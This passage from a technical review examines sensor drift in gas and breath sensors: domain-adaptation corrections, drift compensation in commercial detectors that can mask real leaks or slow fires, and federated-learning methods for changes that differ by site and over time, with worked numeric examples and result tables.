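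The dataset is still in use. Chen, Song and colleagues used it in *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (December 2025) to test a method for recognising known gases and rejecting unknown ones. In each experiment they randomly chose six gases as known and four as unknown, and trained on a random 60% of the recordings of the known gases. The method detected 99.57% of unknown-gas samples at a false positive rate of 5%. The paper cites Imam and Cleland's study but not the analysis that found the flaw in the data.

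Random splits leave that flaw in place. The unknown gases were also recorded in their own weeks, so a model could reject them because their baselines were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues standardised each sensor's signal, which may have weakened this clue, but in the earlier analysis subtracting the baseline was not enough to remove it.

Chen and colleagues also use "drift" for the effect of distance from the gas source. They used recordings from five positions to represent different amounts of drift, since the gas thins out as it travels. But a sensor farther from the source responds normally to a lower gas concentration, so the sensor itself has not drifted.

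The distinction matters because their method rescales each sample's features to length 1, which removes differences in strength and keeps only the pattern. In the earlier two-sensor example, the sensors read 8 and 4 for gas A close to the source and might read 4 and 2 farther away. Rescaling turns both pairs into 0.89 and 0.45. If the first sensor instead loses three quarters of its gain, the readings close to the source become 2 and 4, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.89, the pattern of gas B. Rescaling therefore corrects for distance but not for sensors that age at different rates.

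The high scores at all five positions are weaker evidence than they seem, because each experiment used training and test data from the same position. The threshold for rejecting a gas as unknown differed by less than 0.02 between the nearest and farthest positions, which is better evidence.

Other studies do not separate two causes. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* (2026) uses 640 recordings from five electronic noses of the same design. It attributes the differences between devices to hardware variation and different recording days, and calls both "device-dependent drifts". If one device recorded in spring and another in autumn, a difference between them could come from manufacturing or from six months of ageing. If ageing was the cause, a correction fitted to that difference would stop working once the first device had aged as well.

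### Time and device as inputs

If the device and time of every sample are recorded, a correction can use both. Maximum independence domain adaptation, the method of Yan and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for new features that depend as little as possible on either. It first encodes each sample's device and time as a list of numbers called domain features. The list has two entries per device. They are 1 and the time t for the device that took the sample, and both are 0 for every other device. With two devices and time in years, a sample taken by the second device after half a year has the domain features (0, 0, 1, 0.5).

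The method then appends these domain features, d, to the sensor readings, x, before it looks for a projection, a small set of weighted sums of the inputs. In the simplest, linear version, the new features are

z = W_xᵀ x + W_dᵀ d

where W_x and W_d contain the weights. The second term adds an offset that depends only on the device and the time.

Suppose a new sensor reads 2 for gas A and 8 for gas B. A year later its baseline has risen by 6, so it reads 8 for A and 14 for B. A reading of 8 now means a different gas, so no method that uses the reading alone can be right both times. The feature z = x − 6t, where t is 0 for the new sensor and 1 a year later, is 2 for A and 8 for B both times. Appending domain features such as t to the input lets the method treat identical readings differently when P(Y|X) has changed, as with the breath sensor whose 0.3-volt signal changed its meaning within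 150 days. The offset in the linear version can't correct a loss of gain, which requires multiplying the reading, so Yan and colleagues also use nonlinear versions.

To find the weights W, the method solves

maximise −tr(Wᵀ K_x H K_d H K_x W) + μ · tr(Wᵀ K_x H K_x W), subject to WᵀW = I

K_x records how similar each pair of samples is in readings and domain features combined, and K_d records how similar each pair is in domain features alone. H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term has a minus sign, so it penalizes new features that depend on device and time. The second term is the variance of the new features, weighted by a constant μ. Without it, giving every sample the same value would maximize the objective, since a constant doesn't depend on anything. If μ is too large, the method keeps the drift, because drift also adds variance. The best weights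 are the leading eigenvectors of K_x(−HK_dH + μH)K_x, so the method needs no iterative training. A semi-supervised version adds a third term that rewards dependence on any known labels.

The penalty is weaker than the method's name suggests. Because K_d consists of simple products of domain features, the penalty detects only linear relationships between time and the new features. A feature whose average stays constant while its spread doubles over time would receive no penalty, although it depends on time.

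The method also needs the mix of gases to stay similar over time. In the wind-tunnel data, the gases were measured in separate weeks, so a feature independent of time would carry almost no information about the gas.

### What encoding time added

Yan and colleagues tested two ways of describing a sample's background. One gives only its group, meaning the old or new batch in the 36-month data and the first or second device in the breath data. The other also includes time. The table gives average scores in percent. "With labels" means the projection also used the training samples' labels.

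| | 36-month data, accuracy | Breath data, F-score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.3 | 51.6 |
| Without labels, groups only | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Without labels, with time | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| With labels, groups only | 68.4 | 74.7 |
| With labels, with time | 73.2 | 79.6 |

On the 36-month data, encoding time raised average accuracy by 3.8 points without labels and 4.9 with them. Most of this gain came from batch 8, where accuracy rose from 48.3% to 78.9% without labels and from 50.0% to 79.3% with them. Over the other eight batches, the average gain was only 0.4 points without labels and 1.8 with them. On batch 10, accuracy without labels fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

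The version with time used the batch number as its measure of time, but it also used unlabelled samples from the batches between the first and the one under test, whereas the version with groups used only those two batches. Some of the gain may come from the additional batches and not from knowing their order. The evidence for appending the domain features is more direct. Yan and colleagues removed only that step from the version with labels and time, and average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.1%.

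The breath data combine sensor ageing with a difference between devices. Yan and colleagues collected the samples in 2014 and 2015 with two electronic noses of the same model. They trained five classifiers, each to distinguish healthy people from patients with one disease: diabetes, chronic kidney disease, heart disease, lung cancer or breast cancer. They trained on the first 50 samples of each class from the first device and tested on samples from both devices and later dates.

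Without adaptation, the average F-score was 51.6%. The best version, which used both labels and time, reached 79.6%, while the best competing method reached 69.0%. Yan and colleagues tuned the settings on ten labelled samples per class from outside the training set, so even the versions "without labels" needed a few labels from the new conditions.

Without labels, encoding time barely changed the average score, which was 70.45% with groups and 70.50% with time. Scores for individual diseases changed much more, from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 10.2. With labels, encoding time raised the average by 4.9 points, more than half of which came from a single disease whose score rose by 14.1 points.

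The replacement of aged sensors near day 200 may explain the small effect. Suppose a sensor's response falls steadily from 10 to 5 over 200 days, returns to 10 when the sensor is replaced, and falls to 5 again over the next 200 days. A straight line fitted to all 400 days falls a quarter as fast as the response did, so a penalty that detects only straight-line trends would miss most of the drift. Treating the replacement sensor as a new device, with its own domain features and time restarting from zero, would describe what happened much better.

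Disease studies can repeat the wind-tunnel mistake. If a hospital collects breath from kidney patients in winter and from healthy volunteers in summer, the age of the sensors will predict the diagnosis. *Breath-Dx* (2026) introduces a larger set of breath recordings from several sites and diseases, with standard splits by time for testing how well a model withstands drift. It identifies only one earlier public dataset of this kind, which covers 78 patients with chronic lung conditions and has no such splits.

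### Corrections that hide a real change

The opposite mistake is to treat a real event as sensor drift. In the example above, the feature z = x − 6t cancelled a rise of 6 in the baseline. Now suppose the sensor is accurate and measures a gas at 2 ppm by night and 8 ppm by day, until a leak adds 6 ppm to both. The readings become 8 and 14, as they did when the baseline rose. The method is designed to remove whatever changes with time, so it makes the same correction and returns 2 and 8. The daytime concentration of 14 ppm then looks safe, although it is above the 10 ppm limit.

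Commercial sensors make similar corrections automatically. Senseair, which makes carbon dioxide sensors, describes a function that records the lowest reading over a period such as eight days and slowly adjusts the sensor until that reading equals 400 ppm, the expected level in fresh air. This works if the room regularly fills with fresh air. Amphenol Sensors, which offers a similar function, specifies that the room should be empty for at least four hours a day. In a ward that is always occupied, where carbon dioxide never falls below 700 ppm, the sensor would eventually read 300 ppm too low and show 1,100 ppm as 800 ppm.

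A methane monitor from Qube corrects its metal-oxide sensor in a related way. Its software identifies periods when the air seems clean and compares the sensor's response with the normal background of about 1.9 ppm. If a permanent leak kept the air at the sensor at 5 ppm or more and the software treated the calmest periods as clean air, it would subtract 3.1 ppm from every reading. This kind of correction therefore handles a small, steady leak worse than a large, brief one.

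The best-documented example is the smoke detector. BRE, a British building-research organisation, tested 86 domestic smoke alarms and 107 commercial detectors and found that both became more sensitive as they aged or collected dirt. To avoid false alarms, many detectors compensate by gradually raising their alarm threshold, but smoke from a slow fire also raises the signal gradually.

European standards limit how much this compensation may delay an alarm, as Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda of the detector manufacturer Xtralis explain. If smoke thickens faster than A/4 per hour, where A is the smoke density at which an uncompensated detector sounds, compensation may lengthen the time to an alarm by a factor of at most 1.6, plus 100 seconds. A fire that would set off an uncompensated detector after 4 hours must therefore set off a compensated one within about 6.4 hours. A separate rule prohibits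 compensation from raising the threshold above 1.6 A.

The limit on the delay does not apply when smoke thickens more slowly than A/4 per hour. Massingberd-Mundy and Vayeda conclude that a fire that takes five hours to develop could remain undetected indefinitely. Their conclusion seems too strong if the smoke keeps thickening. At A/5 per hour, the smoke would reach 1.6 A, the highest threshold the second rule allows, after eight hours. But if it levelled off at 1.3 A, a compensated detector might never sound, though an uncompensated one would.

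They also point out that the standards do not require a detector to reverse its compensation. After a day of smoke from a local forest fire, a detector could remain less sensitive once the air had cleared. Xtralis benefits from this criticism because it sells a detector that does not use this kind of compensation. The article describes a test rig that held smoke at a constant low density for 16 hours, but it gives no measured delays for any compensated detector. It therefore shows a gap in the rules but does not document a fire that went undetected. Standards bodies still recognise the problem, and the smoke-detector standard from ISO (2023) includes a requirement on slowly developing fires and an annex on compensation for drift.

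Limiting the total correction also limits how much of a real change it can hide. Suppose a gas detector may adjust its baseline by at most 2 ppm before a technician has to check it with a reference gas. If a leak adds 4 ppm and brings the concentration to 14 ppm, the detector would still read at least 12 ppm, above the alarm threshold of 10. Without the limit, it could subtract the whole 4 ppm and read 10, which would not trigger the alarm. The limit is less useful near the threshold, since 11 ppm could still read as 9.

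It also helps to record the size of each correction. If a baseline normally moves by 0.5 ppm a month, a sudden correction of 4 ppm may mean that the sensor has been poisoned or that the air has changed. A technician can find out which by taking a reference measurement before the software applies the correction. Keeping the uncorrected readings lets an engineer undo a correction that later proves wrong. If the device stores only corrected values, a leak mistaken for drift will be missing from the record as well as from the display.

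## What happens when place, time and equipment change together?

When the baseline of a plant's only detector rises, there is little to compare it with. A company with detectors at several sites can rule out some causes by comparing how each detector changes over time. But the sites differ, the sensors age at different rates, and technicians replace them on different days. Most research on such combined changes comes from federated learning, and nearly all of it simulates the changes.

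### Separating site from time

Let P(k,t) be the data distribution of client k at time t. Hallak and Kem (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay*, use this notation to separate client heterogeneity from change over time. The index of the distribution process is now a pair, the client and the time. The mean reading m can be split in the same way:

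m(k,t) = μ + α_k + β_t + γ_kt

Here μ is the overall mean, α_k is the client effect (how far client k usually lies from the mean), β_t is the time effect that all clients share, and γ_kt is the interaction, meaning any change that affects some clients and not others.

Suppose site A's mean reading falls from 10 to 8 ppm while site B's falls from 14 to 12. The overall mean is 11. Site A is 2 below it and site B 2 above, while the earlier period is 1 above and the later period 1 below. Adding these effects to the overall mean gives all four means exactly (A's later mean is 11 − 2 − 1 = 8), so the interaction between site and period is zero. The gap of 4 between the sites existed before the fall and comes from place or equipment. The fall of 2 at both sites could be due to milder weather or to two detectors of the same make ageing at the same rate.

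If B instead stays at 14, the sites' changes differ by 2, so something happened at A alone. A's detector may have aged, or A may have improved its ventilation. Telling these apart requires further evidence, such as a reference measurement at A.

The split has three practical limits:

- **Number of sites.** With only two, the formula assigns half of A's fall to the shared time effect, although nothing happened at B. With ten sites, nine of them unchanged, the median change is zero and A stands out.
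- **Scale.** If both detectors lose 20% of their gain, A falls from 10 to 8 and B from 14 to 11.2. The falls of 2 and 2.8 look like an interaction, although the same thing happened at both sites. Taking logarithms removes it, because both readings fell by the same factor.
- **Noise.** If each mean comes from 25 readings with a standard deviation of 2, its standard error is 0.4. The difference between the two changes involves four means, so its standard error is 0.8, and a difference of 2 is probably real.

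Swapping the detectors separates the effect of place from the effect of equipment. Suppose site A reads 10 with detector 1 and site B reads 14 with detector 2, and that after the swap A reads 11 and B reads 13. At either site, detector 2 reads 1 higher than detector 1, and with either detector, B reads 3 higher than A. The original gap of 4 is therefore 3 from place and 1 from equipment, provided the air at each site stayed the same during the swap.

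*STORMGUIDE-FL* (Röder and Schleif, 2026) defines a similar split for P(X) alone. Its "dual client heterogeneity" exists when at least two clients have different time-averaged distributions and at least one client's distribution changes over time. The definition measures change over time by the largest change at any client and has no interaction term. In the example, that largest change is 2 whether or not B also falls.

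### How FedDrift creates and merges models

Changes that reach clients at different times are hard for a single shared model to handle. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) shows this with Functional Map of the World, a collection of satellite images labelled by building type or land use. In the images from Africa, places of worship became rarer and single-unit homes more common, while the worldwide mix changed slowly. After a large change in 2014, a model trained on all regions was 48% accurate on Africa and 66% accurate elsewhere.

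Their method, FedDrift, keeps several global models, ideally one for each distinct distribution, which the paper calls a concept. Whenever new data arrive, it works as follows:

1. Each client measures the loss of every global model on its new data.
2. If the lowest loss exceeds the lowest loss at the previous step by more than a threshold δ, the client starts a model of its own. Otherwise it joins the model with the lowest loss.
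3. The server measures how far apart the models are and merges the closest pair, repeating this until every remaining pair is at least δ apart.
4. The clients sharing each model train it by federated averaging.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a client's lowest loss was 0.20. On its new data, model 1's loss is 0.55 and model 2's is 0.24. The client's data have changed, but model 2 already suits them, so the client switches to it. If model 2's loss were 0.50, the client would start a new model.

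The distance between models i and j is

D(i,j) = max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0)

where L_ij is the loss of model i on data from the clients that use model j. If model 1's loss is 0.20 on its own clients' data and 0.26 on model 2's, and model 2's is 0.22 on its own and 0.25 on model 1's, the distance is 0.06. The server then merges the models by averaging their weights in proportion to their amounts of data. It repeats the comparison at every step, because two new models of the same concept may be far apart until they have trained for longer.

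The rule for starting a new model compares the lowest loss at each step only with that at the previous step. If the lowest loss rises by 0.05 a step, the rule never starts a new model, although the loss has risen by 0.5 after ten steps. Continued training may slow that rise, but the rule suits a sudden change at one client much better than a slowly ageing sensor.

### FedDrift's results

Jothimurugesan and colleagues simulated staggered changes on four datasets, with ten clients and ten time steps. Three of the datasets were artificial and one contained handwritten digits. Some simulations had two concepts. Others had four, with several appearing at once and old ones returning. They tested each model on the next step's data and left out the steps at which a change occurred, since no method could have adapted by then.

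Across six combinations of dataset and pattern, FedDrift averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the best existing methods and 94% for an ideal method that was given every client's concept. Its advantage was largest on the digits with four concepts, where it reached 93.8% and the best existing method reached 83.0%. A simpler version that starts one model for all newly changed clients did worse, at 90.7%, because it mixed concepts that appeared at the same time. With only two concepts, FedDrift was not always best. On one artificial dataset it scored 87.3%, while discarding all data older than one step scored 87.9%.

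In the satellite image test, each of five world regions was a client and each year was a time step. FedDrift reached 64.8%, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. When Africa's data changed in 2014, FedDrift moved Africa to a model it had already created for Oceania, and in 2016 it gave Africa a separate model. One region's later data can therefore resemble another region's data more than its own earlier data. The paper classifies the change in these images as label shift, so the result does not show how FedDrift would handle a change in the instrument.

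### Models that should merge but do not

FedDrift's distance is large whenever a model does badly on another group's data, and this can happen even if both groups label the same inputs in the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) that client heterogeneity can therefore stop FedDrift from merging models of the same concept.

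Suppose two sites, A and B, use the same labelling rule, but 90% of A's samples belong to class 1 and 90% of B's belong to class 2. Each site's model misclassifies 5% of its common class and 60% of its rare one. A's model therefore misclassifies 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5% of A's samples and 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 60% = 54.5% of B's. If the error rate serves as the loss, the distance is 0.545 − 0.105 = 0.44, far above a δ of 0.1, so the models stay separate and each learns from only half the data.

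Chen and colleagues' method, FedCCFA, compares only the last layer of each client's network. Every client starts this layer from the same weights and trains it briefly on five samples of each class, so label frequencies have little influence. The server then groups similar layers class by class, which lets two clients share what they have learned about one class but not another. Chen and colleagues assume that P(X) stays the same when P(Y|X) changes, but an ageing sensor changes both.

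### Keeping or discarding old data

Unlike FedDrift, *FedDAA* distinguishes between kinds of change, because the kind of change determines whether old data are still useful. After concept shift, old examples no longer reflect the correct relationship between inputs and labels, but if only P(X) or P(Y) has changed, discarding them makes the model forget conditions that may return.

For each class, a client averages the model's outputs over its samples of that class. The server clusters these sets of averages, called prototypes, and chooses the number of clusters that gives the best separation. If a client's previous and current prototypes fall into different clusters, FedDAA infers concept shift and trains on the current data alone. Otherwise it trains on data from both periods.

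The experiments used three image datasets over six time steps. They simulated concept shift by changing the labels, for example by giving every class the next class's number. They also rotated the images by 0, 120 or 240 degrees to change P(X), and varied the class frequencies. FedDAA's accuracy averaged 71.0%, 66.0% and 52.7% on the three datasets, compared with 62.5%, 58.2% and 44.4% for FedDrift. On the second dataset, CIFAR-10, most of the difference came from data from earlier conditions. At the last step, FedDrift was about 70% accurate on images with the current rotation but only 28% to 48% accurate on images with earlier rotations. FedDAA was 60% to 72% accurate on every rotation.

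An ageing sensor does not fit this scheme well. FedDAA treats a change in P(X|Y) with constant P(Y) as a form of virtual drift and recommends keeping old data in that case. A loss of gain is such a change, but it also alters P(Y|X), so training on both periods gives the model conflicting labels for the same reading. FedDAA would avoid this only if the fault moved the client's prototype into another cluster, which is more likely when the loss of gain is large.

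### Grouping clients by their inputs

*Shift Happens* (Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShiftEx, which creates specialised models called experts and assigns each client to one of them. The usual mixture of experts instead picks a model for each input.

Each client summarises its inputs by the activations in the network's next-to-last layer. It compares these summaries between consecutive time windows using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are the same. It compares its label frequencies separately. The server takes the clients whose data have changed and groups those with similar inputs. Each group uses an existing expert if one was trained on similar inputs, and otherwise trains a new one. Very small groups adjust an expert locally. The server also merges experts whose weights have become nearly the same.

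The researchers tested ShiftEx on five image datasets, with 50 clients for the satellite images and 200 for the others. In four datasets they simulated the changes, for example by adding fog or rotating the images, and gave half the clients a new distribution in each window. They report gains of 5.5 to 12.9 percentage points over existing methods. In individual windows, the margin over the best competing method ranged from 0.04 points in the first window on handwritten characters to 12.0 in the last window on satellite images. On the satellite images, ShiftEx regained 95% of its earlier accuracy within 4 to 19 training rounds after each change, whereas FedDrift did not do so within 51 rounds in three of the four windows.

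Bhope and colleagues deliberately leave out concept shift, because detecting it usually requires labels or expert knowledge. Yet two causes of change they name, sensor wear and recalibration, can alter P(Y|X), which is concept shift. Suppose site A's readings halve because its detector has aged, and site B's halve because of better ventilation. If the two sites were alike before, their inputs are still alike, so ShiftEx would assign them the same expert, even though no single alarm rule is right for both. FedDrift could separate them, because it measures loss on labelled data.

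### Grouping clients by their labels

*Fielding* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving changed clients between groups one at a time works badly when many change at once. In one test on satellite images, the resulting groups became more mixed than the full set of clients. Regrouping everyone after each change is unstable, and it sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 5% compared with selective regrouping.

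Fielding first moves each client whose data has changed to the nearest group. It regroups all clients only if this leaves two members of the same group further apart than a threshold. The threshold doubles when two consecutive changes both cause a full regrouping, and otherwise falls step by step to a minimum of 0.1.

By default, the distance between two clients is the sum of the differences between their label frequencies. If dangerous air occurs in 10% of hours at one site and 30% at another, the distance is |0.1 − 0.3| + |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.4, out of a maximum of 2. This takes little computation, but it cannot detect an ageing sensor, because ageing leaves the label frequencies unchanged. Li and colleagues say that concept shift rarely occurs without a change in label frequencies, and suggest that clients also track their training loss to detect such cases.

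The researchers used three datasets with recorded changes and one with simulated ones. The table compares Fielding with groups formed once at the start and never updated:

| Dataset | Clients | Average change in label frequencies (maximum 2) | Accuracy, fixed groups | Accuracy, Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 302 | 0.30 | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| Cityscapes street video | 217 | 0.14 | 76.3% | 78.8% |
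| Waymo street video | 212 | 0.14 | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Open Images, simulated stream | 5,078 | 1.18 | 19.9% | 44.0% |

Updating the groups added 24 points in the simulated stream but only 2.5 to 4 points on the recorded data, where the changes were four to eight times smaller. Large gains on simulated streams are therefore a poor guide to the gains in a real system.

Published comparisons between these methods also conflict. Two papers compared Fielding and FedDrift on satellite images with 50 clients. Bhope and colleagues found that Fielding's best accuracy was below FedDrift's in all four windows, and 48.3% against 54.1% in the last. Li and colleagues found that Fielding reached FedDrift's final accuracy 1.67 times as fast. The results differ partly because the first comparison measures accuracy after a limited number of rounds and the second measures training time. Each paper's results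 also favour its own method.

All these methods reveal more than ordinary federated averaging with secure aggregation does. FedDrift sends a model trained by a single client to all the other clients, and Fielding sends label frequencies to the server. ShiftEx sends summaries of inputs and labels, which the server processes inside protected hardware.

### Moving devices and changing streams

When a device moves, differences between places become changes over time. *C2FL* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026) simulates 50 devices in four regions, each with its own distribution of handwritten characters. One fifth of the devices move to the next region every 30 rounds. A moving device's data changes abruptly each time it crosses a boundary, even though the distribution within each region stays fixed.

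Nearby devices form a group and average their models. A device that moves keeps its old samples and continues to train on them (replay). It also adopts the new region's model gradually, with a weight that rises by 1/30 each round to 0.3 after nine rounds. Without replay, a moving device quickly lost its accuracy on regions it had left. Devices using both techniques largely kept that accuracy and scored best overall. However, the devices could store unlimited samples, which a small sensor could not do.

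The work of Röder and Schleif shows that differences between clients and changes within them can need separate remedies. Clients could label at most 100 samples per round from a stream of images, which the researchers had sorted to simulate gradual change. One remedy was SCAFFOLD, the correction for client drift described earlier. The other was a sampling rule that favours images unlike those already chosen. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy after 100 rounds was:

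| Differences between clients | Federated averaging | With SCAFFOLD | With the sampling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 30.0% | 36.1% | 33.0% |
| High | 31.8% | 31.6% | 38.4% |
| Moderate | 31.7% | 30.1% | 39.2% |

SCAFFOLD raised accuracy only when the clients differed extremely, although it made early training about three times as fast in every case. The sampling rule helped most when the clients differed less. All the accuracies are low because the network was small and trained from scratch on few labels.

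### Simulated change and real sensors

The table lists the data behind the experiments described above:

| Study | Simulated change | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|
| Jothimurugesan and colleagues (FedDrift) | Three artificial datasets and handwritten digits | Satellite images |
| *FedDAA* | Three image datasets | None |
| Bhope and colleagues (ShiftEx) | Four image datasets | Satellite images |
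| Li and colleagues (Fielding) | Open Images | Satellite images and two sets of street video |
| Domini and colleagues (C2FL) | Handwritten characters | None |
| Röder and Schleif (STORMGUIDE-FL) | Image datasets sorted into streams | None |
| Hallak and Kem | None | Air-quality and weather measurements |

Three of the four studies with recorded change use the same collection of satellite images. In the street videos, "time" is the order of frames within a clip, and a clip is too short for a camera to age. No experiment in the table tests an ageing or replaced sensor at a client. The two-device breath study described earlier included both, but its researchers pooled the data in one place.

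Hallak and Kem come closest to a network of physical sensors. They used records from 12 air-quality stations in Beijing to forecast temperature, fine-particle pollution and wind speed 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. Each station has its own alarm threshold, calculated from its forecast errors in an initial period:

threshold = median error + 1.4826 × median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of an error from the median. For errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9, the median is 1.2, this distance is 0.1 and the threshold is about 1.35. The single large error hardly affects the threshold. A station raises an alarm only if its error stays above the threshold for several forecasts in a row. Because the threshold is fixed, the station can detect a slow rise in error that FedDrift's step-by-step comparison would miss.

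An alarm at any station starts a training round at all 12 stations, so that the changed station does not dominate the shared model. Each station trains on recent data and stored samples, with about 80% of the stored samples from the initial period and 20% from recent weeks or days. In all nine combinations of quantity and forecast length, this method gave the best balance between adapting to new data and retaining what was learned from old data, about 11.4% better than the strongest alternative.

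The alarm would respond to a sudden sensor fault, but it could miss slow ageing, because the station checks its forecasts against readings from the same sensor. Suppose a simple model forecasts that tomorrow's pollution will equal today's, and the true values are 100 today and 110 tomorrow. An accurate sensor gives an error of 10. A sensor that has lost half its gain reads 50 and 55, so the error falls to 5 and the forecasts appear to have improved. If the alarm sounded for a faulty sensor, all 12 stations would retrain, and the faulty readings would influence the model they share. A reference measurement at the station would avoid both problems, and the station could correct its readings before training.
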